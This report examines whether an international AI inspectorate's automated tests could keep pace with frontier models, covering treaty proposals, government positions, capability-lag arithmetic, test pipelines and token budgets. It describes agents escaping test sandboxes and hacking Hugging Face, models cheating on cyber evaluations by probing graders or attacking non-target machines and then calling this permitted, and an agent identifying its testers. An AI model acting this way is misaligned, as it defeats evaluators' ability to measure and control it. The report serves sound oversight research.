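# Can an international inspectorate's automated tests keep pace with the most capable AI models?

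## What an international AI inspectorate would do, and what keeping pace means

An international AI inspectorate is a proposed body that would test the most capable AI models on behalf of many governments, under a treaty or similar agreement. No such body exists as of December 2026. Most proposals are based on the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), the Vienna organisation whose inspectors check that states keep nuclear material out of weapons. As with the IAEA, a state that joined would accept outside inspectors and in return gain some assurance about the other members. Inspectors can weigh enriched uranium, but an AI model is a large file of numbers, and nobody knows what it can do until somebody tries it on hard tasks. A more capable model usually follows within months. Keeping pace therefore means measuring new abilities soon after they appear, and whether an inspectorate could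 do that depends on the money, staff, computing power and early access that states and companies would give it.

Frontier models are the most capable AI models, including unreleased ones. Only a few companies, called frontier developers, build them, because training (the long computation that sets a model's numbers) takes huge and expensive data centres. Belfield (2024), in *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI*, estimated that international rules could focus on five to ten companies.

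An evaluation is a test of what a model can do. In an automated evaluation, software sets up the task, runs the model and scores the result. AI agents (models that use tools and act over many steps) increasingly do parts of that work. A program might give a model a copy of a company network with a known weakness, let it work for some hours, and then check whether it retrieved a file from a locked server. Testers often express the result as a time horizon, which is the length of the tasks a model completes at a stated success rate, measured in the hours a skilled person would need. A model with a time horizon of 16 hours at 50% completes about half of the tasks that would take a skilled person 16 hours, though the model may finish them much faster.

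### What the inspectors would test for

Three abilities come up again and again: help with cyberattacks, help with biological weapons, and autonomous AI research.

Cyberattacks have the most real-world evidence. The Center on International Cooperation's *From the General Assembly to the Security Council* (2026) reports that in July 2026 a swarm of OpenAI's agents broke out of their testing environments, coordinated through an unauthorised message board and hacked Hugging Face, a platform where developers share models. On 30 November Andy Burnham, the British prime minister, told a parliamentary committee that there was evidence that AI had assisted in an attack on the work and pensions ministry, according to The Straits Times' *Britain’s Burnham warns AI could outpace human control, calls for global action* (2026). Cyber ability is also the easiest of the three for software to score, because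 a break-in either succeeds or fails.

Biological weapons capabilities are harder to test because examiners can't let a model help make a real weapon. Instead, testers ask it to plan or troubleshoot laboratory work, or they run uplift studies, which compare what people can do with and without the model's help. Software can run the first kind of test quickly, but an uplift study can go only as fast as its human volunteers work.

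In autonomous AI research, AI systems do the work of building the next AI systems. *How AI is being used to build AI*, a primer dated 30 November 2026 from Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI), describes agents that already write code, repair research infrastructure and run experiments, while people still set priorities and judge which results to pursue. This ability does little direct harm, but the worry is that it speeds up progress in all the others. AISI warns that progress could become too fast for anyone to measure what models can do. An inspectorate would therefore be testing for the ability most likely to make its own tests out of date.

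### The proposals for an agency

Academics, companies and public figures, among them the Pope and the UN secretary-general, called for an "IAEA for AI" in mid-2023, mostly without saying what it would do. Belfield's paper, written in 2024 and circulated in 2025, is the fullest attempt to describe such a body. He proposes an International AI Agency that would set safety standards, monitor and inspect, and spread the benefits of AI to its members. It would grow in five phases. National institutes would first test a generation of frontier models, then build structures for sharing data, and governments would agree common safeguards at summits. The agency would then begin to monitor compliance, and finally try out audits and inspections of data centres. The inducement to join would be access to advanced AI chips, which a companion agreement would deny to countries outside the regime. Belfield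 thought building all of this might take years or decades.

Critics of the nuclear analogy have argued that states do not agree on the danger and that software, unlike uranium, is intangible. Belfield answered that the key states agree to a remarkable degree, and that training a frontier model is as physical as anything in the nuclear industry, requiring tens of millions of chips and the output of a large power station by 2030 if trends hold. The second answer supports monitoring better than testing, because satellite photographs of a data centre can show that training is under way but little about what the resulting model can do. Belfield also conceded that the case weakens if better algorithms, or training spread over many small sites, loosen the link between a model's ability and visible hardware.

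In 2023, Robert Trager and colleagues proposed a rival design, an International AI Organisation. It would certify countries by checking that each has adequate rules and enforces them, whereas Belfield's agency would inspect companies and data centres itself. A body that certifies countries learns about a new ability only after a national regulator has measured it, so its delay is the regulator's delay plus the time it takes to check the regulator's work.

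In *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, Scher and Thiergart (2024) considered how countries such as the United States and China might evaluate each other's models. They named three difficulties: making sure the model under test is the real one, keeping the process secure for both sides, and making the tests effective. Special chip features that let only jointly approved code run, and keep each side's secrets from the other, might help with the first two. They had no comparable remedy for the third, since the science of evaluation was at an early stage. They also suggested that an AI system trusted by both sides could evaluate a rival's model without passing on its secrets. That idea is close to an automated inspectorate, but they said it needs favourable developments in the technology.

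*Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) uses the example of a rule that developers may deploy a powerful model widely only after tests show its risks to be manageable. It divides verification into checking that declared models have the properties their developers claim and checking that there are no undeclared models. Evaluations help only with the first task, so even an inspectorate that tested declared models promptly would miss hidden ones unless it had another way to find them.

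### Where governments stand

The proposals moved from research papers into diplomacy in September 2026. On 21 September, Finland's president, Alexander Stubb, and Norway's prime minister, Jonas Gahr Støre, launched a joint statement calling for tighter control of frontier models. It then had the backing of 22 leaders from 20 countries, according to the President of the Republic of Finland's *Presidentti Stubb ja Norjan pääministeri* (2026). When the Dutch government published the statement the next day, it was backed by leaders and ministers from 21 countries and the European Commission. The official English text, the President of the Republic of Finland's *A Call for Control of Frontier AI Models* (2026), gives as one reason that capable systems had recently got round testing safeguards.

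*Dutch government publishes frontier AI control call* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that the signatories want companies to test every model before launch and let qualified outside experts assess it, with enough access to judge the risks. They want governments to coordinate standards and share reports of serious incidents. They also want UN members to "consider" a new international body that would set standards, verify compliance and convene states when AI capabilities cross agreed thresholds. The body could not convene states until someone had measured those capabilities.

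The leaders of Germany, Canada, Australia, Spain, the Netherlands and Singapore signed, but the United States, China, Britain, France, Japan and India did not. Nearly all frontier developers are American or Chinese companies, so the signatories could give an inspectorate legitimacy and some money, but very few models to inspect.

A day later the UN Security Council held its first meeting devoted to the safety risks of increasingly capable AI. The heads of two frontier developers supported international measures. Dario Amodei of Anthropic asked for evaluation and verification systems that would let states assess frontier models, and Sam Altman of OpenAI asked for common standards for measuring capabilities, according to Xinhua's *UN meeting calls for stronger governance, global cooperation on frontier AI* (2026). The American government disagreed. Michael Kratsios, the White House science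 adviser, said that worries about control were no reason to pause development or to constrain it with a "new global governance structure", as quoted in ABC News' *For the sake of humanity, please control the AI technology we created* (2026).

Kratsios had already taken this position a year earlier, when he told the same Council that the United States would "totally reject" centralised control and global governance of AI by international bodies, according to the Arms Control Association's *UN Addresses the Promise and Perils of AI*. Nextgov's *US opposes global AI standards but sees value coordinating on ‘real-world harms’* (2026) quotes Jacob Helberg, an under secretary of state, who in June 2026 called the White House "highly skeptical of supranational bodies in the business of governance". Helberg left room for working with allies on particular security threats, and by the autumn the United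 States had a narrow deal with China on AI incidents. The US government has therefore shown some interest in exchanging warnings, but so far none in a treaty body with a right to test American models.

China's position is less clear. Its government does not oppose international oversight within the UN framework, according to The Irish Times' *Are global controls needed for AI?* (2026). At the Council, its ambassador, Fu Cong, spent much of his speech warning against technology cliques and "digital hegemony" and recommending open-source models, which anybody can download. Neither statement commits China to letting foreign examiners test a model before its release. Some groundwork exists outside government. *US-China Verification of Frontier AI* (Shih, Song and colleagues, 2026) draws on the two countries' past cooperation to explore how they might check each other's safety commitments.

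Britain has offered to act as go-between. In 2027 it takes over the presidency of the G20, the group of large economies that includes the United States and China. Stanciuc (2026), in *Andy Burnham seeks global AI deal via UK G20 presidency*, reported Burnham's claim that Britain's ties to the EU, Washington and Beijing, and its testing expertise, let it act as an "honest broker". *We need to draw a line in the sand* (Prime Minister's Office, 2026) gave more detail on 30 November. Burnham wants a "Manchester Compact" with four guardrails: AI does what people want, and people can step in when it goes wrong; developers are open about risks and quick to report incidents; independent experts can check how developers manage those risks; and the technology serves good ends and stays out of the wrong hands. AISI is to publish details of new international standards before the G20 meets in Miami.

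The guardrail on independent experts is the relevant one for an inspectorate, but it does not specify who the experts are, who pays them or whether a developer may refuse them. Chatham House's *How the UK should push for safer AI* (2026) identifies the obstacle as Britain's need for support from the United States and China.

Governments have also made softer commitments in the meantime. On 9 November, governments, researchers and some of the largest AI companies pledged to test the most powerful models for dangerous capabilities and to share warnings about serious incidents (Teige, *Finland's AI Safety Push*, 2026). The resulting *Paris Declaration on AI safety and security* (Government.nl, 2026) is based on the idea that no state, company or international organisation can manage all the risks alone. Such a pledge can lead to more testing, but it gives no outside body the right to test the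 models.

### The nearest thing that exists

Several governments already run institutes that test frontier models, on budgets far below what the developers spend. In November 2024, ten members founded the International Network of AI Safety Institutes, and they have since renamed it the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science. The members are Australia, Canada, the European Union, France, Japan, Kenya, South Korea, Singapore, the United Kingdom and the United States. In AISI's *International consensus and open questions in AI evaluations*, they agree that evaluators should state what a test is for, publish enough for others to repeat it, check transcripts for errors, and report how much effort went into drawing out the model's best performance (elicitation).

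They had not agreed on what evaluators should test first when money, people and time are short, how much of a dangerous result to publish, or how to test a whole AI system rather than just the model inside it. An inspectorate would need answers to all three questions before its first inspection.

The network's one large advantage as a base for an inspectorate is that the United States belongs to it, though China does not. The network's published work concerns methods and gives no member the right to examine a model made in another's territory. Burnham's offer to open AISI's "capabilities and expertise" to other countries may matter more, because one well-equipped national institute could then test on behalf of many states without a treaty. It could still test only the models that developers chose to show it.

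### Capability lag

An inspectorate has to keep its capability lag, L, short. L is the number of months between when a developer's model first has an ability and when the inspectorate has a valid measurement of it. This lag has three parts.

L = L_access + L_build + L_run

L_access is the wait until the inspectors can use the model. L_build is any further wait for a test hard enough to measure the ability, and it is zero if the inspectors have one ready when the model arrives. L_run is the time to run the test, score it and check the result. Suppose a developer shares a model two months after it first had some ability, the inspectors need three more months to build a suitable test, and running, scoring and checking take one month. L is then six months. Better software shortens L_build and L_run but not L_access.

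The starting point is hard to identify in practice because an ability can emerge partway through training, in a saved version of the model that nobody has examined closely, and the developer may not notice at once. Outside estimates of L will therefore tend to be too low.

How much a given lag matters depends on how fast the frontier moves. Let H be the frontier's time horizon and D its doubling time, the months in which H doubles. If growth is steady, the horizon after t months is H × 2^(t/D). A finding that is L months old describes the frontier as it was L months ago, so it understates the present horizon by a factor of

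2^(L/D)

If the doubling time D is 4.7 months (measured values vary with the kind of task and the period), a finding three months old is too low by a factor of about 1.6, one six months old by about 2.4, and one twelve months old by about 5.9. When an inspectorate reports a 20-hour horizon based on six-month-old results, the best model can therefore manage tasks of about 48 hours. If the results were a year old, the true figure would be about 117 hours. If D fell to three months, the same six-month lag would make the finding too low by a factor of 4 instead of 2.4.

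### Matching the developers, or warning in time

"Keeping pace" can mean matching the developers or giving warning in time. To match the developers, the inspectorate must learn what a model can do about as soon as its makers do. That requires a lag, L, close to zero, and in practice a place inside the company during training. To give warning in time, the inspectorate only needs to tell governments about a dangerous ability early enough for them to act before it does harm.

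The second bar is lower because inspectors can set the alarm below the danger. Suppose that governments need W months to respond, and that some harm becomes likely once the frontier's time horizon reaches a certain level. The inspectors must then raise the alarm when they measure a horizon of

danger level ÷ 2^((L + W)/D)

With D at 4.7 months, a lag of six months and a response time of three months, the divisor is about 3.8. If the danger begins at 200 hours, the alarm should be set at about 53 hours. With a lag of twelve months, the alarm threshold drops to about 22 hours. A slow inspectorate can still give warning, but only by sounding the alarm over models that are still far from dangerous. Governments may put up with that once or twice, but it is hard to imagine a developer halting a release for it every few months.

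The calculation depends on three assumptions: growth is steady, someone can specify the danger level in advance, and the time horizon is a fair proxy for danger. The last assumption is weakest for biology, where one missing piece of know-how may matter more than the ability to work unaided for a long time.

The length of the warning also depends on when harm can begin. Criminals cannot misuse a model through a public service before its release, so inspectors concerned with misuse have until the release date, which may come months after the ability first exists. Loss of control can happen before release, as when OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face during OpenAI's own testing. A model that speeds up AI research also does so as soon as its developer starts using it. For loss of control and faster AI research, the deadline is therefore much closer to when the ability appears, and the lower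 bar is not much lower than the higher one.

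## The steps of an automated test and which of them AI agents can speed up

AI agents can shorten two of the three parts of an inspectorate's lag, building a test (L_build) and running and checking it (L_run), though some of the work in each is hard for them to speed up. For example, testing whether a model can break into a company's network takes nine steps. Inspectors can finish the first four before the model arrives, but they need the model for the last five.

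| Step | What goes in | What comes out | Who does it now |
|---|---|---|---|
| Choosing the risk | Knowledge of attackers and targets | A route to harm, and the ability it depends on | Risk specialists |
| Writing tasks | The route to harm | Tasks, each with a rule for scoring | Domain experts and engineers |
| Timing people | Tasks and skilled people | Hours each task takes a person | Paid experts, with testers watching |
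| Building a sealed environment | Tasks and security rules | Simulated machines cut off from real ones | Engineers |
| Elicitation | The model, prompts and tools | The set-up in which the model does best | Researchers |
| Running the attempts | The set-up, tasks and computing power | A transcript of every attempt | Software |
| Scoring | Transcripts and scoring rules | Marks | Software and AI graders |
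| Reading the records | Transcripts | Faults, refusals and cheating | AI tools and human reviewers |
| Reporting | Marks and known faults | A finding that officials can use | Researchers |

In October 2024, AISI's *Early lessons from evaluating frontier AI systems* gave target times for whole tests, in three tiers. Light tests, which are fully automated, take a few days to run, or one to two weeks including quality checks and the report. Standard tests add manual elicitation and some expert probing, and take one to two weeks. For the most worrying results, AISI planned full expert probing and sometimes uplift studies, which can take several weeks. Agents now work on much longer tasks than they did in 2024, but these targets give a baseline for each kind of work.

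### Building the test

Inspectors begin by describing a route to harm: who would misuse the model, against what, and which part they could not manage alone. *What Makes an Evaluation Useful?* (2025), a set of best practices with examples from cybersecurity, also starts by linking the threat to the test. The route affects even small details of the test. If the worry is an inexperienced criminal, the prompts should show that inexperience, and AISI suggested taking them from recorded conversations between such users and AI systems. If models do well in one branch of hacking and badly in another, the test has to cover several branches. An AI agent could draft a route to harm, but AISI noted that detailed ones often need highly sensitive information about attackers, which governments tend to keep to themselves. This step causes little delay because one route can be used to test many models.

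AISI writes many of its cyber tasks as capture-the-flag challenges, in which the model must find a string of characters hidden in a target computer. Digital Watch's *GPT-5.5 ranks among strongest models in UK cyber evaluation* reports that the institute's suite has 95 narrow tasks in four tiers of difficulty, alongside longer simulations of whole attacks.

Even adapting somebody else's test takes weeks. *Developing and Maintaining an Open-Source Repository of AI Evaluations* (Abbas, Waggoner and Olive, 2025) describes how volunteers add to Inspect Evals, a public collection that AISI helped to create. One manager and five to ten engineers spend five weeks moving published tests into a common format. They run a leading model on part of each test and check that the score falls within 5% of the original. The scores often differ by more than that because the original researchers didn't report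 a setting. To save money, the volunteers often check only 10–20% of the questions or spend at most $100, so they may miss rare cases.

The collection held more than 70 tests in July 2025, and AISI counted more than 200 in June 2026, a gain of about a dozen a month. An inspectorate could use all of them for free. But because the tests are public, a new model may have been trained on the answers, so somebody has to write new tests for the most dangerous abilities and keep them private.

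AI agents can help write the code for a simulated company network, since it is ordinary software. An agent that plants a weakness in the network can also write out the steps that exploit it, which proves that the task can be solved. It is harder to show that there is no easier way in, and an expert still has to judge whether success in the simulation would mean success against a real company. Abbas and colleagues had people read the logs of each new test to confirm that a leading model or a person could finish it and that broken tools were not lowering the score. They wanted to automate these checks too, mainly because each update to a test meant repeating them.

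Testers need human timings to turn a pass rate into a time horizon. The choices AISI lists for such comparisons include how skilled the people are, whether they can use the internet, how long they have, and whether they have an incentive to try hard. A task that takes a skilled person 40 hours fills a working week, and software can't shorten that time. Testers can pay several experts to work at once, so ten such tasks need not take longer than one if enough experts are available.

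Biology tests also involve laboratory work, and a bacterial culture grows no faster when an AI agent plans the experiment. AISI found human uplift studies too slow to cover every worrying ability. Some biology work is moving into software, where agents can work at their own speed. In October 2026 AISI published a test of whether coding agents could rebuild biological AI tools from limited information. Such a test cannot show whether a novice with an AI model could carry out a laboratory procedure.

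The model's commands run in the sealed environment, or sandbox. AISI's *The Inspect Sandboxing Toolkit* provides the software for it, and in June 2026 the institute published an Engineering Playbook on the rest of its testing platform. The Playbook covers layers for writing tests, isolating them, controlling and auditing calls to developers' models, giving researchers somewhere to work, and running the largest open-weight models (those anyone can download) on supercomputers. AISI spent two years building all this, and a new inspectorate could start testing sooner by copying much of it.

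Security is harder to copy. During 2026, agents under test at several organisations, including AISI, took actions against real people or systems that their operators had not intended. In response, AISI announced in August that it had paused its riskiest cyber tests. On 1 October, AISI's *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (2026) set out three changes: tighter control of internet access, monitoring of tests as they run, and a review of the design of the tests and their environments. Most testing could then resume. The pause lasted at least a month, during which automation could not have produced results from the paused tests.

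The first change also has a drawback. AISI had let the agents use the internet because a real attacker would have it. Without internet access, the test is safer but less realistic, and the score may understate what the model could do for a criminal.

AI can do some of the security work. In July 2026 AISI reported using frontier models to search its own research platform for misconfigurations. People still have to decide how much risk to accept and be ready to stop a test. Australian government guidance of 12 November 2026, *Securing AI testing environments*, tells organisations to rehearse emergency shutdowns and to use passwords and keys that expire quickly. It also warns against relying only on prompts or the model's own safeguards.

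### Running and scoring it

Once the model arrives, researchers try to get its best performance out of it. They change the prompts, give it tools, train it further on similar tasks and try to get past its safeguards. METR (2024), an independent evaluator, proposed starting with very basic elicitation, then looking at the remaining failures and judging which ones more work would probably fix. An agent could do much of this, since it is trial and error and every variant produces a score. Researchers have to keep the practice tasks separate from the test tasks, or they will tune the set-up to the test and overestimate what the model can do.

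The limit of a model's abilities is unknown, so someone has to decide when to stop looking for it. In 2024 AISI said it was far from being able to claim that its methods came close to what a determined attacker could draw out of a model. The measured limit also depends on the token budget, which is how much text the model may process on each task.

Inspect, the toolkit that AISI made public in May 2024, runs the tests. A researcher describes the task, the tools and the scoring rule, and Inspect tests one model after another and keeps detailed logs. Apollo Research, another independent evaluator, gave up its own system after trying Inspect for three months, and METR has built its testing platform on Inspect. Separate bodies can therefore run the same test in the same way, which an inspectorate would need if several states were to trust one result.

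Running a test usually means repeating it, because a model that fails a task once may solve it on the next attempt. Testers often fix the number of attempts in advance, although the number they need depends on the results. As a rough rule, to estimate a success rate p to within 10 percentage points either way, with 95% confidence, takes about

3.84 × p × (1 − p) ÷ 0.01 attempts

Estimating a model's success rate on a task to the same precision takes about 96 attempts if the model succeeds half the time, but only about 18 if it succeeds 95% of the time. If a tester makes 96 attempts at every task, most of the attempts at the easy ones are unnecessary.

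AISI's *Optimal stopping* describes optstop, a tool that makes this decision while the test is running. As results come in, it estimates the range in which the true success rate probably lies, both for each task and for a group of tasks as a whole. It stops the test when the range is narrow enough or is no longer changing. Otherwise the test runs to its planned length. If the estimated success rate is below 1%, optstop requires more data before stopping, because a single rare success may be what the inspectors are looking for.

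*Knowing When to Stop*, the paper behind optstop, reports a trial of the tool with 200 tasks and ten attempts at each. The tool cut the 2,000 planned attempts to between 60 and 860, a reduction of between 57% and 97%, and left the overall conclusions unchanged. The trial covered nine settings, which combined three kinds of scoring with weak, middling and strong performance.

An inspectorate should expect to save less. AISI used public tests of mathematics, science and writing, in which an attempt is far shorter than an agent's attack on a network. It also warned that a test with fewer planned attempts has less to cut, and long agent tests usually have few because each attempt costs so much. Attempts can also run side by side, so cutting some of them mainly saves computing power rather than time.

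Scoring is the most fully automated step. Capture-the-flag tasks only require checking whether the model submitted the right string. For open-ended answers, such as advice on a failed laboratory procedure, AISI uses AI models as graders. The graders follow marking guides written by human experts, and AISI checks their marks against the experts' own. The experts spend their time writing guides and marking samples, so the time they need grows more with the number of subjects than with the number of answers.

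### Reading the records

A score may be wrong for reasons that only the transcripts reveal. In a 2025 study, AISI analysed 6,390 transcripts from nine models, which had each made ten attempts at each of 71 cyber tasks. One model had refused to take part in about 30% of its attempts. It typed variations of "I'm sorry, but I can't comply" into the answer box, which it used 60,000 times over 710 attempts. AISI could not say whether the model was able to solve the tasks it had refused, so its pass rate may have understated its hacking skill.

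Many of the transcripts were longer than 10,000 words. If that were the average, one person reading 250 words a minute would need about 4,300 hours, or more than two working years, to read them all. AISI read a sample by hand, searched the rest for telltale phrases, and had another AI model label messages in some of them.

Transcripts have since grown much longer. *Transect* (Pilditch, Voudouris and colleagues, 2026) examined a single attempt by an agent to research and write a machine-learning paper. The agent and the 79 sub-agents it started produced almost 13 million tokens (word fragments), 89% of them from the sub-agents. That is nearly ten million words, or about 16 weeks of full-time reading.

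Transect, the tool they built, reduces that reading. For each family of tests, researchers write a file that explains the task and defines the kinds of activity to look for. Ordinary code extracts facts such as token use and messages from the human operator, and AI models label what the agent was doing at each stage. Transect then puts the facts and labels on one timeline, with links to the original passages. The research agent's timeline showed mostly operational work and writing, with little sign of sustained work on new hypotheses. A final mark for the paper could have hidden this.

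Software of this kind can work quickly. The research organisation Transluce used its tool Docent to find out why the newer of two OpenAI coding models had scored 11.4 percentage points lower than the older one on a test of computer tasks. Transluce's *Diagnosing a performance regression on Terminal-Bench with Docent* (2026) reports that finding the cause took less than an hour. The newer model had run out of time on 49% of its attempts, against 29% for the older one, and the instructions never mentioned a time limit. On tasks where neither model ran out of time, the newer one scored 7 points higher. An inspectorate that published only the raw scores would have told governments that the newer model was less capable.

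The people who build these tools still want humans to check the results. Transluce's *Introducing Analysis Plans* (2026) warns that coding agents may misread data or pick out examples that suit a misleading story, and that these problems won't be visible in the finished analysis. Transluce therefore has the agent lay out its analysis so that a person can check every step. Transect can ask several AI models to judge the same passage and report how far they agree, but Pilditch and colleagues point out that agreement doesn't show the judgement is right. Checking that requires a comparison with a human expert's verdict. They also note that reviewers' time can't grow in step with the length of transcripts and the pace of new models. An inspectorate would have the same problem, and faster software alone could not solve it.

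### Cheating and whether a result counts

In July 2026, AISI's *Cheating behaviour in frontier model evaluations* reported that every model the institute had checked for cheating in its cyber tests had tried to cheat. AISI defines cheating as taking a forbidden or out-of-scope shortcut to the goal, whether or not the model intended to deceive anyone. Some models searched the internet for solutions, while others attacked a machine that was not the target or probed the testing software for the answer. The Decoder's *Every frontier AI model tested by Britain's safety institute tried to cheat* reports that there were five models, from OpenAI and Anthropic, and that GPT-5.4's cheating rate was 14.1%.

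AISI found these attempts by using another AI model as a monitor, which read each transcript and labelled suspicious actions. The researchers revised the monitor several times to cut false alarms and tested it on cases of cheating that people had found. The monitor can still miss some attempts, so the true rates are probably higher.

Two methods that take less effort did not work. When AISI asked models what they had done, they called their cheating wrong less than half the time, and some described it as permitted. The models' written reasoning often did not mention the cheating, and in some cases a model considered whether an action would be cheating and then went ahead. AISI therefore also has people review transcripts for every capability result it publishes. As far as AISI knows, no successful cheat has got into those results.

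Other evaluators have found cheats that worked. CAISI, the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation, built an AI tool to search its old transcripts and found models that had looked up walkthroughs and answers to cyber challenges online. According to AISI, cheating also significantly affected METR's evaluation of GPT-5.6 Sol. In the worst case, cheating can make a result worthless and waste the time spent on the test.

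In AISI's study, more capable models cheated neither more nor less often than weaker ones. AISI's explanation is that the rate depends on how developers train a model as well as on how capable it is. But a more capable model may hide a shortcut better, so checking could get harder even if the rate stays the same.

A model may also work out where it is being tested. In April 2026 AISI put an agent in a sandbox on its own platform and tried to hide the surroundings from it. The agent still identified the institute by name, inferred the identity of one of its human operators and pieced together a timeline of some of the institute's research. A model that recognises who is testing it might behave differently than it would with a customer, and a reviewer reading the transcript may not be able to tell.

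METR proposed that evaluators finish with a report in which they address each red flag and vouch for the validity of the whole test. A report can appear quickly. The Star's *Inside the British lab hunting for dangers lurking in AI* (2026) reports that AISI released its findings on Mythos, an Anthropic model, six days after the company announced it. But the six days are counted from the announcement, not from the day AISI got access, and AISI used kinds of challenge and simulation on which it had already tested earlier models.

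### The limit on the speed-up

Suppose a share s of the time that a test takes is work that AI agents cannot speed up, and that they do everything else k times faster. The whole test then becomes faster by a factor of

1 ÷ (s + (1 − s)/k)

As k grows, the second term shrinks towards zero and the factor approaches 1/s. Computer engineers call this Amdahl's law. If s is 20%, the test can never run more than five times as fast.

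In a ten-week test, s = 20% means two weeks of fixed work and eight weeks that agents can speed up. Agents that work ten times faster cut the eight weeks to 0.8, so the test takes 2.8 weeks, about 3.6 times faster. Agents that work a hundred times faster cut the total to just under 2.1 weeks, or 4.8 times faster. Halving the fixed work to one week helps more, because agents that are only ten times faster then finish the test in 1.8 weeks, while even infinitely fast agents would take two weeks if the fixed work stayed the same.

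Automation can also add to the fixed share. If faster agents produce so many transcripts that people need an extra week to check them, the ten-week test takes 3.8 weeks instead of 2.8, and the limit on the speed-up falls from 5 to about 3.3. Cheating adds to the checking, because more attempts mean more suspicious cases that people have to review.

AISI's light tier from 2024 is a rough example. The whole process took one to two weeks, including "a few days" of testing. If testing took three days, eliminating it would leave four to eleven days of checking and reporting, making the process only 1.3 to 1.8 times faster. Transcript tools have presumably shortened the checking since then, but an inspectorate that automated only the running of its tests would still gain little speed.

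The share s has to be measured in calendar time. If ten experts time ten tasks in the same week, s includes one week, not ten. If inspectors finish timing the human experts before the model arrives, that work doesn't delay the test, as long as the tasks they chose turn out to be hard enough. Cyber tests benefit most from this because software does the scoring and people mostly handle security and review. Uplift studies in biology benefit least. If volunteers need three weeks of a four-week test, AI agents can make it at most a third faster.

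## How much computing power a credible test needs

AI agents can take over much of the labour in a test, but someone still has to supply the computing power for every attempt. The amount depends mostly on the token budget for each task. Tokens add up quickly because an agent rereads much of its earlier work at every step. A budget that is too small can also change the result. If a model would have broken into a network after 8 million tokens but the test stops it at 2 million, the inspectors record a failure.

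### A score is a curve

One long attempt also shows how the model would have done on any smaller budget. Testers note how many tokens the model had used when it first succeeded, and can then work out the score for any budget B:

S(B) = attempts that succeeded within B tokens ÷ all attempts

As B increases, the score rises and eventually flattens. If it was still rising when the test stopped, the reported score is only a lower limit on what the model can do.

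In March 2026, AISI and the security company Irregular ran some of their private cyber tests with much larger token budgets than usual. AISI's *Evidence for inference scaling in AI cyber tasks* reports that each doubling of the budget raised the success rate by about the same number of percentage points. In its example, a model that succeeds 5% of the time at 2 million tokens might reach 30% at 50 million. That is about 4.6 doublings, so each one adds about 5.4 points. Gaining another 5.4 points would mean doubling the budget again, to 100 million tokens per attempt.

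Such a curve has to level off somewhere. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute's *Inference Scaling and the Future of Training Compute Thresholds* found that it did so for every generation of models examined, but that the largest useful budget grew over time. A budget that was large enough for last year's models may therefore be too small for this year's.

A fixed budget can also make a slow set-up look weak. *Benchmarks as Software* (2026) tested OpenAI's models in two harnesses (the software that connects a model to its tools). One harness scored much higher within the default time limit, but most of the gap disappeared when both had more time.

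### What the British study found

The most thorough evidence comes from two AISI publications in mid-2026. The technical paper, *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation* (McFadyen, Jorgensen and colleagues, 2026), covers up to 12 models from OpenAI and Anthropic on seven benchmarks. The researchers ran six of the models on five public benchmarks in mathematics, software, medicine and expert knowledge. For the two cyber benchmarks, they reused AISI's earlier results from ten and five models.

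Each model attempted a task five times under each set of conditions. When the record of an attempt grew too long for the model to process, the model wrote a summary and continued from there. It could also submit an answer, think again and submit another. In half the attempts at the public benchmarks, the software showed the model whether its answer was right.

The table shows how much the average score rose between the budget that testers usually allow and the larger one in the study.

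| Benchmark | Tasks | Usual budget (tokens) | Larger budget (tokens) | Average gain (percentage points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FrontierMath (mathematics) | 12 | 1 million | 10 million | 11.7 |
| Humanity's Last Exam (expert knowledge) | 100 | 64,000 | 5 million | 11.9 |
| Terminal-Bench 2.0 (command-line work) | 86 | up to 7.3 million | 10 million | 1.3 |
| SWE-Bench Pro (software repairs) | 100 | up to 16 million | 30 million | 0.3 |
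| HealthBench (medical advice) | 100 | 16,000 | 10 million | 0.3 |

The two software benchmarks gained little because their usual budgets are already large. AISI's *More compute, more capability*, which presented the wider findings in July, reports a gain of about 25% on software tasks when the budget rises from 1 million to 10 million tokens. HealthBench, by contrast, is flat, as all six models levelled off within the usual 16,000 tokens. AISI's explanation is that extra computing power helps most where an agent can check its own work, for example by running code or trying out an attack.

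Cyber tests are therefore the most sensitive to the token budget. On AISI's 71 narrow cyber tasks, the scores of all ten models were still rising at 50 million tokens. About 8% of the tasks, or roughly six, were solved only with a budget of 10 million tokens or more. The other cyber benchmark, The Last Ones, simulates a 32-step attack that would take a human expert about 20 hours. No model finished it on a budget below 30 million tokens.

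AISI also converted the cyber results into time horizons, here the length of task that a model completes 80% of the time. The horizon at the frontier was about 2 hours with 2.5 million tokens per task and about 14 hours with 50 million. The smaller budget therefore understated the same models' horizon by a factor of seven. If the horizon doubles every 4.7 months, an inspectorate that tested a model on the day it was finished, but with the smaller budget, would get a result about 13 months out of date.

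The token budget also affects how fast progress appears. AISI's doubling time of 4.7 months came from tests at 2.5 million tokens. For models released over the past year, the trend was about 60% steeper at 50 million tokens than at 2.5 million. The Decoder's report on the study gives doubling times of 40–50 days at the larger budget and 67–91 days at the smaller. These figures cover one year and one kind of task, so they are a weak basis for long-range projections. But if the true doubling time is nearer two months than five, each month of lag leaves an inspectorate much further behind. At a doubling time of 50 days, the smaller budget alone would still be equivalent to a delay of almost five months.

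The evidence is mixed. *Holistic Agent Leaderboard*, which covers 21,730 agent runs on nine benchmarks, found that setting models to reason harder lowered their accuracy in most cases. AISI noted that METR's results suggest the gains may not continue for all software tasks. Newer models also do worse than their predecessors on 10–30% of tasks, depending on the benchmark. However, McFadyen and colleagues used one simple harness for everything and describe their results as a conservative lower bound. For cyber tests, at least, a score at a few million tokens is no longer a credible measure of what a frontier model can do.

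### Longer tasks need more tokens

An inspectorate also has to know how large a budget is large enough. AISI looked for the fewest tokens that any agent had needed to solve each of 211 software tasks from METR and 78 of its own cyber tasks, and compared them with the time a skilled person would take. The result was a power law:

tokens needed = k × (human hours)^a, with a between 0.7 and 1.0

Here k is a constant that depends on the tasks. Doubling a task's length multiplies the tokens by between 1.6 and 2. The law describes the successful attempt that uses the fewest tokens, so the token count depends more on how much work the task requires than on how wasteful the agent is. Redwood Research's *Distinguish between inference scaling and "larger tasks use more compute"* similarly distinguishes models that use more tokens because they try harder from models that use more because they have more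 to do.

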